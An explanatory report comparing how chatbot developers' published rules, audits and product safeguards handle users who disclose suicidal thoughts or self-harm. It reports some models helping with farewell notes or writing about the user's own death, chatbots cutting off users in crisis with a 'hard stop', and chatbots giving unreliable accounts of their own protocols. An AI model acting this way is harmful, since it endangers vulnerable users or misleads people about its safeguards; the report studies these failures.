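# Do AI Developers Share a Baseline for Responding to Suicide and Self-Harm Disclosures?

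## What does it mean to have a shared baseline for suicide and self-harm disclosures?

People discuss their mental health with general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and with companion chatbots, which maintain a social or emotional relationship with the user. Some users write that they want to die or that they hurt themselves. A message that reveals this, directly or indirectly, is a disclosure. The company that trained the model and the operator, which is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, both affect what happens next. They are often the same company.

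A shared baseline would be a minimum that every developer follows in responding to a suicide or self-harm disclosure. Developers largely agree on a few of the elements it might include, especially referring the user to a hotline, text line or emergency service (in the United States, anyone can call or text 988). But no common, binding minimum covers all of those elements, and the systems differ a great deal after the first reply.

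*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that chatbots respond alike to a first disclosure but differ once the user refuses help. The study, run in September 2026, used 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, each opening with a disclosure. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. The scripted user then turned the help down up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated it through all ten. It isn't obvious which did better, since the Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe and Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked.

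Even the agreement on the first reply may be narrower than 99.7% suggests. Nix (2026) reported in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* on research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Nepal and colleagues opened with fairly plain statements in English and tested models without the instructions that companies add in their own apps, so their figure probably shouldn't be generalized to vaguer messages or to every product.

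A second point of near-agreement is that current models hardly ever encourage suicide. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. It found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. These models would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death, and occasionally with farewell notes. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that referrals and harmful help increasingly appear in the same reply. A minimum standard that only required a hotline number would therefore allow such replies.

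### Four meanings of "shared baseline"

The phrase can refer to at least four different states of affairs:

- Companies publish similar rules for what their chatbots should do.
- Chatbots behave similarly, whatever the companies have published.
- Evaluators measure all chatbots with the same test.
- The same legal duty binds every company.

Any one of these can hold without the others, and people who disagree about whether a baseline exists are sometimes talking about different ones.

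Inflection AI's and Anthropic's published rules look alike. Inflection's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) commits its chatbot Pi to acknowledging the user's distress immediately, encouraging the user to seek support and directing them to local crisis resources. Anthropic's protocol for Claude also combines training, detection and connection to crisis support. Both companies use the same supplier, ThroughLine, for their crisis resources, as Anthropic explains in its account of the Claude banner.

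A product can fall short of what its developer has promised in writing, though. OpenAI advertised parental notifications for dangerous chats when it announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. That October, Common Sense Media published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. OpenAI disputes the test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, a company spokesperson said that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none produced a timely alert.

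Chatbots can also behave similarly without a published rule. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compared companies' public policies as of February 2026 and found nothing about suicide or self-harm in the terms of use of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the 17 chatbots that all gave a referral in the September audit. But no rule requires this similarity to last. Nepal and colleagues compared five chatbots with their immediate predecessors, and in all five pairs the newer version stopped recommending outside help earlier than the older one did.

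Models can also be compared on a common test, but a score doesn't oblige anyone to change a model. Transluce, for example, scored every model on the same 14 behaviours, with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There are also several tests. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open one that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Whoever writes a test has to decide what a good reply is, and clinicians don't fully agree on that. When OpenAI had clinicians rate its models' replies as desirable or undesirable in 2025, they agreed 71–77% of the time.

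A California law that has applied since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to refer users to crisis services when they express suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide. This requirement led Inflection AI to write and publish its protocol. But the law covers only one type of chatbot in one state. And according to Nepal and colleagues, current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses the referral. Two operators could therefore both give the required referral and then respond to a refusal in opposite ways.

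For users, the most important sense of a shared baseline is that models behave alike. People could rely on a minimum only if something, legal or otherwise, kept that behaviour consistent after the next model release.

### The clinical background

Clinicians place self-harm and suicide risk on a range. Saltz and Leibowicz start it with non-suicidal self-injury, deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Passive suicidal ideation, a wish to be dead without intent to act, comes next, followed by active ideation, planning, intent, preparation and attempt. Self-injury and suicidality often occur in the same person, and past self-injury raises the risk of suicide, but the two are distinct and therapists treat them differently. In dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for both, people who self-injure learn other ways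 to cope with intense emotion, while people with suicidal thoughts may need more intensive safety planning. Giving the same reply to every disclosure would therefore serve some users badly.

People can move in both directions along this range, toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation. This is a problem for any system that judges each message on its own or assesses the risk only at the first disclosure.

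Many clinicians judge severity with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured set of questions that gives different providers a common language. Level 1 is a wish to be dead, and level 2 is active but non-specific thoughts of suicide. Level 4 is some intent to act without a specific plan, and level 5 is intent with a specific plan. Nepal and colleagues adapted their opening messages from these levels and found that chatbots responded more strongly to more severe disclosures, but that the response depended much more on the chatbot than on the severity.

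Rating how serious someone's suicidal thoughts are today doesn't let anyone predict with any certainty what that person will do. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an estimate by Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-injury, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Someone labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, and someone labelled "high-risk" may be harmed by an intervention they no longer needed. A baseline can reasonably require a chatbot to respond well to what a user has disclosed, but not to identify in advance who will attempt suicide.

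Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) trains members of the public as "gatekeepers" who ask a person directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and then connect them to it. One participant in Partnership on AI's preparations for a March 2026 workshop suggested thinking of chatbots in this role, rather than as emergency services in themselves. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, nearly every first reply referred the user to help and 72.6% asked about the user's safety, but persuasion was mostly missing. Of the 8,818 later replies that urged outside help, 2.0% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

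A safety plan is a document that a clinician and a patient write together. It lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people who can offer support and emergency contacts, and it includes steps to make the means of an attempt harder to access. A hotline number is at most one item in such a plan. It doesn't cover how the person's crises begin or what has helped before, and it is of little use to someone who won't call, perhaps for fear of the police or involuntary hospitalisation. Anthropic's help page for Claude lists helplines and a digital safety plan as separate kinds of support.

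In a warm handoff, a provider connects the person directly to the next helper instead of passing on contact details. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals. They contrast the warm handoff with what others call the hard stop, a reply that gives a crisis referral and declines to continue the conversation. They doubt that a hard stop is adequate support, even though it provides resources, and they suggest that cutting off a user in crisis may itself do harm.

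### Where a company can act

Saltz and Leibowicz sort the places where a company can intervene into three layers: model, product and policy.

At the model layer, developers train the system to prefer certain replies and then try to provoke failures, a practice known as red-teaming. For one update in 2025, more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal replies, rating the model's actual replies and advising on the approach.

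The product layer is what the user encounters around the model, such as banners, age settings and parental controls. On Claude.ai, for example, Anthropic runs a classifier, a small separate model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with ways to reach a human helper. Classifiers make errors. OpenAI has acknowledged that some content it meant to block got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

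Policy covers the rules and the review process: which conversations go to a human reviewer, and whether the reviewer may alert anyone.

The distinction matters because many operators build on another company's model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send messages to the model and receive its replies. These operators get the effects of the model's training, but not necessarily the developer's banner or reviewers. Meta, for instance, publishes a classifier called Llama Guard that has a category for suicide and self-harm, but leaves it to those who build on its models to turn the protection on. The distinction also complicates testing. If one company puts its crisis referral in the model's reply and another puts it in a banner, a researcher who tests both through the API will see only the first.

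It is unclear how much the outer layers change a chatbot's replies. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, which they reached through APIs. They scored the replies on 22 safety criteria, not all of them about suicide. The failure rate was 43.3% without special instructions, and fell to 24.9% with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) written with teenagers in mind. Transluce (2026) compared companies' consumer apps with the bare APIs and found that, resource banners aside, the apps were not generally safer. Together, these results suggest that well-aimed instructions are an easy way for operators to make chatbots safer, at least for teenagers, and that the big developers' apps weren't fully using them.

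### How many people disclose

The most widely used figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The second figure counts messages rather than users, and it includes milder and less direct signs.

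OpenAI got these numbers by searching real ChatGPT traffic with a detection system built around written guides to sensitive conversations. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods and its users changed. The main difficulty is that these cases are rare. At 0.05%, a million messages contain 500 real cases. If a detector caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, it would produce about 495 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones, so only about one flag in twenty would be real. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of screening for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases. Its post doesn't include error rates for the detector, so outsiders can't tell how far off the 0.15% might be.

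Bentley et al. (2026) put this tiny share at roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week. By September 2026 OpenAI reported more than one billion weekly users, which would raise the number to about 1.5 million if the share had stayed the same, but OpenAI's own warning makes that assumption very uncertain. The figure also leaves out much of what a baseline would have to cover. As OpenAI worded it, the weekly share counts explicit signs of planning or intent, so it omits users who express only a passive wish to be dead and users who self-injure without wanting to die. The number of people who make some kind of disclosure in a week must therefore be higher, by an unknown amount.

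Comparable numbers for other chatbots are scarce. As of May 2026, Google had released none for Gemini, the second-largest platform by share, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). To estimate the total for the United States, the paper applies OpenAI's 0.15% to users of all the main platforms, on the stated assumption that people behave alike on each. That may be roughly true of general-purpose assistants, but it seems much less likely to be true of companion chatbots, whose users come for an emotional relationship.

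## What do developers' published rules tell their models to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish fairly specific accounts of how their models should answer a disclosure. Google, Meta and xAI have mostly published prohibitions on harmful content, which don't specify what the chatbot should tell the person. Reviewers disagree about whether DeepSeek has published anything on the subject.

The tables in Saltz and Leibowicz's primer provide the broadest comparison, covering these six companies as of February 2026. Most of the companies provide access to crisis resources, and they differ mainly in how much else the chatbot offers. Some chatbots use techniques that resemble therapeutic care, while others give only a hotline referral. A later summary, Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, describes a similar range and sorts the responses companies are trying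 into six common types.

Some entries in the tables don't quite match the companies' own documents. For ChatGPT, Saltz and Leibowicz list "grounding exercises", in which a person calms down by naming things they can see and touch. The October 2025 OpenAI post they cite contains such an exercise, but in a sample reply to someone with a delusional belief. For Claude, their main example is reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The Anthropic post that is the source for that entry also states directly what Claude should do when someone discloses suicidal thoughts, which is more relevant.

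### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, addresses suicide and self-harm disclosures in two sections.

OpenAI's rules forbid the model to encourage or enable self-harm. The model should also convey that the user isn't alone and that people and resources can help. If the user is in imminent danger, the model should always advise them to seek help immediately. The same approach applies when the user hasn't stated any intent but the context strongly suggests a credible risk to their life. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user describes a serious setback and then asks a practical question that would be harmless on its own. OpenAI counts a sympathetic reply that simply answers the question as a violation.

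The second section covers mental health conversations more generally. Here OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge the user's feelings and, "when appropriate", encourage them to seek support or offer crisis resources, ideally local ones. The model shouldn't judge, offer unrealistic reassurance, pretend to know what the user is going through, diagnose, or recommend specific treatments. It should aim to help the user feel heard rather than fix the problem. It should also "never change or quit the conversation", which rules out the hard stop.

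OpenAI illustrates its rules with a user in the United States who admits to suicidal thoughts. The approved reply acknowledges how painful the situation is, suggests talking to someone the user trusts, and lists 988 and a crisis text line. OpenAI marks three other replies as violations. One changes the subject, and another tells the user how much there is to live for. The third says the chatbot isn't a therapist, then encourages the user to find one and gives a hotline, so a crisis referral alone doesn't satisfy OpenAI's rules. OpenAI doesn't explain what is wrong with this reply, but presumably the problem is that it doesn't acknowledge what the user has just said.

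The *Model Spec* always requires the model to advise immediate help when someone is in imminent danger, but otherwise leaves it some discretion over whether to provide a hotline number. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI describes a firmer practice for suicidal intent. It trains ChatGPT to direct the person to professional help, using 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere. Neither text makes clear whether the model must give a number to someone who wishes to be dead but does not intend to act.

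OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. With GPT-5 it introduced "safe completions", a training method that teaches the model to help as far as it safely can, for instance with a partial or high-level answer, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. In the relevant *Model Spec* example, the approved reply declines to give information about methods, refers the user to crisis support and offers to keep listening.

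This text dates from October 2025, when OpenAI extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list new rules for teenagers, among other changes, but no changes to the self-harm rule for adults. That rule probably still applied in August 2026, although both revisions included small edits that the notes don't itemise.

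### Anthropic and Google

In its December 2025 post, Anthropic says it wants Claude to respond to a disclosure "with care and compassion" and to point the user towards human support where possible, such as a helpline, a mental health professional, or trusted friends and family. In its protocol, Anthropic adds that it designed Claude to remain supportive when users express distress, because reducing isolation, helping people regulate their emotions and making sure they feel heard are critical to stabilising someone in crisis. Unlike OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the protocol does not explicitly ban quitting the conversation, but stopping abruptly would be difficult to reconcile with it.

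Anthropic also aims to prevent Claude from producing content that promotes or facilitates suicide or self-harm. The more difficult matter is what to do with requests that might or might not be dangerous, and here Anthropic's tests are more informative than its rules. Anthropic sorts its single-message tests into three groups:

- Clearly concerning requests, such as a user in crisis asking for details of self-harm methods.
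- Benign requests, for example about suicide prevention research.
- Ambiguous requests, including fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress.

Anthropic treats refusing a benign request as an error. In longer conversations, it checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, provides resources "without being overbearing", and avoids both refusing and sharing too much. From these criteria, an outsider can get a reasonable idea of what Anthropic is looking for, but not how Claude should decide a particular ambiguous case. Anthropic largely defines an appropriate answer through training data, which combines people's feedback on Claude's behaviour with examples based on the company's thinking about Claude's character.

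OpenAI may handle ambiguity somewhat differently. The section of its *Model Spec* on illicit behaviour tells the model that it should typically assume good intentions when intent is unclear, and should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI didn't write this rule for self-harm, where its instruction to respond to a credible risk takes precedence, and a question about someone's safety isn't meant to determine whether to refuse them. Still, a clarifying question that Anthropic would welcome might not fit well with OpenAI's general rule.

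Google's published policy differs most from OpenAI's. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the guidelines for the Gemini app bar outputs for "Dangerous Activities". If a prompt is flagged as highly likely to involve suicide or self-harm, the model redirects the user to crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation. Stopping the conversation this way would violate OpenAI's rules.

Gemini probably doesn't always follow this policy. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) asked several chatbots about safety protocols, and Gemini 3 replied that it stays engaged with a user in distress but refuses requests that could facilitate self-harm. This is weak evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, chatbots can't reliably report on their own design. But in the September 2026 audit by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash also kept replying through ten refusals of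 help. The audit tested the bare model, though, and a filter in the Gemini app might end some conversations that the model would continue.

### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Meta publishes its Llama models for others to build on and also runs its own chatbots. Its acceptable use policy for Llama prohibits using the models for suicide or self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz describe optional protections from Meta that can block replies which "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. Because these protections are optional, what a Llama-based chatbot does after a disclosure depends largely on the operator. For Meta's own chatbots, the clearest published rule concerns teenagers.

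xAI's acceptable use policy, from January 2025, prohibits promoting or facilitating harm to human life, including the user's own. Saltz and Leibowicz note that this prohibition stands even though xAI's chatbot Grok allows explicit content in some modes. They also list sharing crisis resources as one of Grok's interventions, with a warning that it is reportedly inconsistent.

*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* reports that a website search on 23 December 2025 found a self-harm policy at DeepSeek but none at xAI. Saltz and Leibowicz, however, found a relevant policy at xAI and no mention of self-harm in DeepSeek's terms of use.

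The two findings on xAI may both be right. The website search looked for an open discussion of how the company *responds* to problems such as self-harm, and a ban on facilitating harm doesn't describe a response. The disagreement over DeepSeek is harder to resolve. The search went beyond DeepSeek's terms of use, so it may have found a policy published elsewhere on its websites, but the paper records only a "yes" and doesn't describe the policy. Neither review identifies a published instruction on what DeepSeek's model should tell someone who discloses suicidal thoughts.

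The same paper reports that Grok 4, when asked for its protocol, described one that resembles OpenAI's rules. Grok 4 said that if the risk is "genuine and imminent", it de-escalates, directs the user to crisis resources, encourages them to reach out immediately and offers to stay and talk. xAI may well have trained it to do this. But a chatbot can also generate a plausible protocol from training text about good crisis support, so the answer shouldn't count as one of xAI's published rules.

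### Rules for minors

The companies' rules differ more for minors than for adults. OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT and gives its model additional rules for them, Meta redirects teenagers when they bring up suicide, and Anthropic doesn't allow minors on Claude.ai.

OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles, for users aged 13 to 17, to the *Model Spec* in December 2025. OpenAI says the model should refuse to take part in immersive roleplay about self-harm or to help a teenager conceal harm, and should encourage the teenager to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds that the model should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources. The company also commits to putting teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals, and to applying the under-18 experience when it isn't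 confident of a user's age.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a further revision in August. ChatGPT should no longer use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. When comforting a teenager after a disclosure, it can therefore acknowledge their pain but shouldn't claim to feel it too.

Some press coverage has made the teenage version of ChatGPT sound more restrictive than OpenAI's published principles. The title of Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (2026) suggests that suicide is off limits. A year earlier, ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors* described a company memo about limiting discussion of suicide or self-harm, which seems closer to the principles. The Under-18 Principles build on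 the rules for all users, so ChatGPT should still respond supportively and continue the conversation when a teenager discloses suicidal thoughts.

DRG News (2025) reported in September that Meta had announced it was blocking its chatbots from talking with teens about self-harm and suicide, and directing teens to expert resources instead. Under the two companies' stated rules, a 15-year-old who raised these subjects should get a very different response from Meta's chatbot than from ChatGPT.

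Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Neither its post nor its protocol has separate rules for replying to a teenager who uses the service anyway. The remaining entries in the tables by Saltz and Leibowicz also concern access more than replies. They list parental controls for children aged 13 and under at Google, a minimum age of 13 and a "Kid's Mode" at xAI, and a reference to each country's age laws at DeepSeek.

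### The rules side by side

The OpenAI and Anthropic columns in the table below come from those companies' own documents. The other columns come from the February 2026 tables by Saltz and Leibowicz, except for Meta's rule for teenagers, which comes from DRG News. "No entry" means that these sources give no rule on the point, though the company may still have one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
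|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crisis referral** | Always in imminent danger, otherwise when appropriate | Yes, where possible | Yes | Teens: yes. Llama: up to the operator | Listed as a practice, reportedly inconsistent | No entry |
| **Refusal of method information** | Yes | Yes | Covered by the ban on "Dangerous Activities" | Llama: policy bars self-harm uses, blocking is optional | Covered by the ban on facilitating self-harm | No entry |
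| **Empathy** | Yes | Yes | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| **Continued conversation** | Yes, the model should never quit or change the subject | Yes, Claude should remain supportive | No, after a high-probability flag | Teens: no. Adults: no entry | No entry | No entry |
| **Fiction and roleplay** | Under 18: no immersive self-harm roleplay. Adults: general ban on enabling self-harm | Treated as ambiguous, may also trigger a crisis banner | No entry | No entry | Ban also applies in explicit modes | No entry |
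| **Minors** | Extra rules for ages 13–17 | Not allowed on Claude.ai | Parental controls at 13 and under | Chatbots redirect teens to expert resources | Minimum age 13, "Kid's Mode" | Refers to national age laws |

Few of the rules cover fiction in detail. OpenAI's self-harm section doesn't mention it, and a ban on "enabling" self-harm leaves unclear whether helping with a poem about dying would count. Anthropic allows legitimate fiction but also treats it as a possible sign of distress, which is why stories centred on suicide can trigger the crisis-resources banner. This matters because Transluce found that newer models would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death. A developer could prevent that with a stricter rule, but it would probably make models less helpful to people who write about suicide for other reasons, including to make sense of their own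 past.

The rules also barely distinguish between suicidal thoughts and non-suicidal self-injury. OpenAI prescribes the same supportive, safety-oriented approach for both, and Anthropic covers both in a single protocol. Neither published text requires a model to tell the two apart as therapists do, though a model might do so because of its training.

### What kind of rule is it?

Two companies can forbid the same thing and still give their models very different instructions, because the rules take different forms.

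Google flatly prohibits certain outputs. Such a rule is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but on its own it gives the model no guidance about how to treat the person. Google provides that guidance by including a redirect.

In September 2025, OpenAI ranked the rules in its *Model Spec* by five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Here "developer" means an operator, a customer who builds on OpenAI's API. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. User-level rules are defaults that operators and users can explicitly override.

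OpenAI's ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule, as is the duty to advise immediate help in imminent danger, so both apply wherever the model is used. The section on empathy, which also bars the model from quitting the conversation, is at user level, so operators may be able to override it. Suppose an operator builds a Spanish-learning app on an OpenAI model and instructs it to discuss only Spanish. If a learner discloses suicidal thoughts, the model must still respond supportively and must not help them hurt themselves. But as the levels are written, the operator's instruction probably permits the model to steer back to Spanish afterwards. In its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI commits not to let customisation override anything above the guideline level. It encourages operators to do the same but doesn't require it.

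Usage policies are a third kind of rule, and they bind the customer or user rather than the model. xAI's acceptable use policy and Meta's policy for Llama are examples. In addition to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) publishes usage policies that prohibit promoting suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A usage policy gives a company grounds to act against someone who uses its chatbot to encourage others to hurt themselves. It helps much less when someone discloses their own suicidal thoughts, because that person hasn't necessarily broken any rule and the policy doesn't specify how the model should reply.

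Much of Anthropic's protocol describes what the company has trained or designed Claude to do, without ranking the aims or marking particular replies as violations, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. This also makes it harder to show that a specific reply broke the protocol. OpenAI's worked examples at least let an outsider compare a real reply with an approved one.

All of these rules are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and that the public version may leave out some details. Some of the detail is in guides that the company calls taxonomies. OpenAI says they describe ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations, and that it uses them to train and measure its models. Leaving details out can also be safer because, as OpenAI points out, a detailed policy on hazardous information may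 itself contain that information. A precise public list of what a model must never reveal about self-harm would have this problem. The absence of a rule from a company's public documents is therefore only weak evidence that its model has had no training on the point.

### The same disclosure under two sets of rules

An adult in the United States might tell a chatbot that they have been wishing they were dead, without mentioning a plan or intent.

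Under OpenAI's rules, the model should first acknowledge the user's pain and tell them they aren't alone. It would probably suggest talking to someone they trust and mention the 988 crisis line, although the rules don't strictly require the number when there are no signs of imminent danger. It should then keep discussing the subject and let the user say more.

Under Google's policy, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe it, if a message is flagged as high-probability self-harm, the user gets crisis resources and the chatbot doesn't continue the conversation. For other messages, the redirect doesn't apply, and the policy as they summarise it doesn't specify what the reply should contain. OpenAI's rules would better serve a person who wants to talk but isn't ready to call anyone. The argument for Google's approach is presumably that a chatbot that stops talking can't make things worse by what it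 writes next, a risk that was more serious when models were less reliable. Whether avoiding that risk outweighs the harm of cutting someone off is as much a clinical question as a technical one.

Anthropic's rules would lead to a reply close to OpenAI's, perhaps with a question about what the user meant. OpenAI tells its model to encourage support "gently" and never to quit, and Anthropic wants its model to offer resources without being overbearing. If the user answers that they don't want to call a helpline, neither set of rules specifies whether the model should repeat the suggestion, ask what is putting the user off, or let it go. Two models could follow these rules and still respond differently from the second reply onwards, so the differences that Nepal and colleagues measured after a refusal don't necessarily mean that any model was breaking its developer's rules.

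### What the documents have in common

Across the six companies, the common ground consists of:

- **A ban on encouraging or facilitating self-harm.** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have one in some form. For Meta's Llama models and for xAI it is part of a usage policy. DeepSeek is the uncertain case.
- **Crisis referral.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google include it in their rules, as does Meta for teenagers. For Grok, the tables list it as a practice rather than as part of xAI's policy. The conditions vary, and OpenAI makes advice to seek immediate help unconditional only in imminent danger.
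- **Some provision for age.** All six have one, but they range from extra rules for the model to a ban on minors, and they share no minimum reply to a teenager who discloses suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are more similar to each other than to the other developers' rules. Both companies tell their models to respond with empathy, suggest friends and family as well as professionals, avoid diagnosing or recommending treatment, and continue supporting the user after the referral.

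## How do chatbot products detect risk, and when do they involve another person?

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar written rules for how their models reply to a disclosure, but their products differ in whether anyone besides the user may learn of it. Anthropic describes no step beyond the crisis banner that a flagged conversation triggers. OpenAI may also have a person review the conversation and then alert a parent or a contact the user has chosen. Neither company documents calling the police because an adult seems at risk of suicide.

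### From message to banner

If an adult tells Claude that they have been having suicidal thoughts, the model writes a reply, and a classifier separately scans the conversation. A classifier typically scores how likely a text is to belong to some category, and the product acts if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more people at risk, but it also flags more people who are writing a novel or worrying about a friend.

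Anthropic accepts many of those extra flags. Its protocol lists fiction about self-harm and requests for advice on helping someone else as moments when resources may be useful. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone who could use it. Users can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and ignoring it does not affect their account. The nonprofit Koko provides the digital safety plan, which is free and anonymous and takes about five minutes.

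Because the detector is separate from the model, the banner can appear even when the model's reply contains no referral. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude in March and found that it offered crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis, including a way to call or text 988 from the platform. Claude kept to this response when the testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

In ChatGPT, the same message could trigger more safeguards. OpenAI uses classifiers to check the model's replies as well as the user's messages. It automatically blocks replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who aren't logged in. It blocks images of self-harm for everyone.

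OpenAI can also change which model answers. *OpenAI adds parental controls and expert guidance to ChatGPT* describes a router that sends conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, even if the user picked a different model. OpenAI reasoned that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, OpenAI's October 2025 update also routed sensitive chats to safer model versions. OpenAI's 2026 posts on its safeguards don't mention the router, so it's unclear whether it still works this way.

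A single message may not be enough to detect risk. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that only emerge over a long conversation or across several. The post is mainly about violence towards others, but the same difficulty arises with suicide risk.

The other large developers document much less. In the tables that Saltz and Leibowicz compiled in February 2026, Google has a safety filter for dangerous content, Meta leaves detection to the companies that build on Llama, and the entry for xAI lists no detector. They also cite a December 2025 assessment in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found no public safety framework for DeepSeek.

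### Finding the right hotline

A crisis referral is little use if the number doesn't work where the user is. Anthropic selects resources by the user's location from a directory that ThroughLine maintains. Anthropic says the directory covers more than 170 countries, and that a user in the United Kingdom sees Samaritans and one in Japan sees Life Link.

ThroughLine also runs Find a Helpline, the international directory that OpenAI uses, and supplies Inflection AI. The companies' documents show no agreed standard for referrals, but several of the companies now depend on the same list. This list is probably the closest thing to shared infrastructure in this area, and an error in it could affect users of several chatbots.

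Operators that reach a model through an API have to match users to local crisis lines themselves. The model generally doesn't have a user's location unless the operator's product supplies it, so it has to infer the location from the conversation or list several countries' numbers. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce a chatbot reply that lists crisis lines for the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, plus an international directory. Another reply in their primer refuses the request and gives only a link to the International Association for Suicide Prevention, so a person in distress has to search for a number.

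### Who else might find out

After a referral, a company has four more options, which differ in who learns of the disclosure and what happens if the system was wrong.

| Step | Who learns of the disclosure | Documented use for self-harm | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Referral only** | Nobody, unless the user makes contact | Anthropic and OpenAI, and in some form Google, Meta and xAI | The user dismisses a banner or skips a sentence |
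| **Human reviewer** | Trained reviewers working for the company | OpenAI, before it alerts a parent or contact | A stranger has read a private conversation |
| **Notice to a parent** | A parent or guardian with a linked account | OpenAI, for teenagers | Worry or conflict at home |
| **Notice to a chosen contact** | One adult the user named in advance | OpenAI, for adults who opt in | An awkward conversation, and perhaps less trust in the feature |
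| **Emergency services** | Police or medical responders | No confirmed practice. OpenAI pledged it in 2025 for some minors | An unneeded police visit, possibly involuntary hospitalisation |

Anthropic's protocol does mention internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as user reports or third-party referrals. Under these procedures, Anthropic assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. The assessment presumably involves a person, but Anthropic doesn't say so or list the possible responses.

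OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page current in October 2026, says that safety notifications for parents are on by default once a parent and teenager link their accounts. If the system detects a possible serious self-harm concern, trained reviewers evaluate it before OpenAI notifies the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and includes support resources, but no part of the conversation. OpenAI warns that this isn't real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

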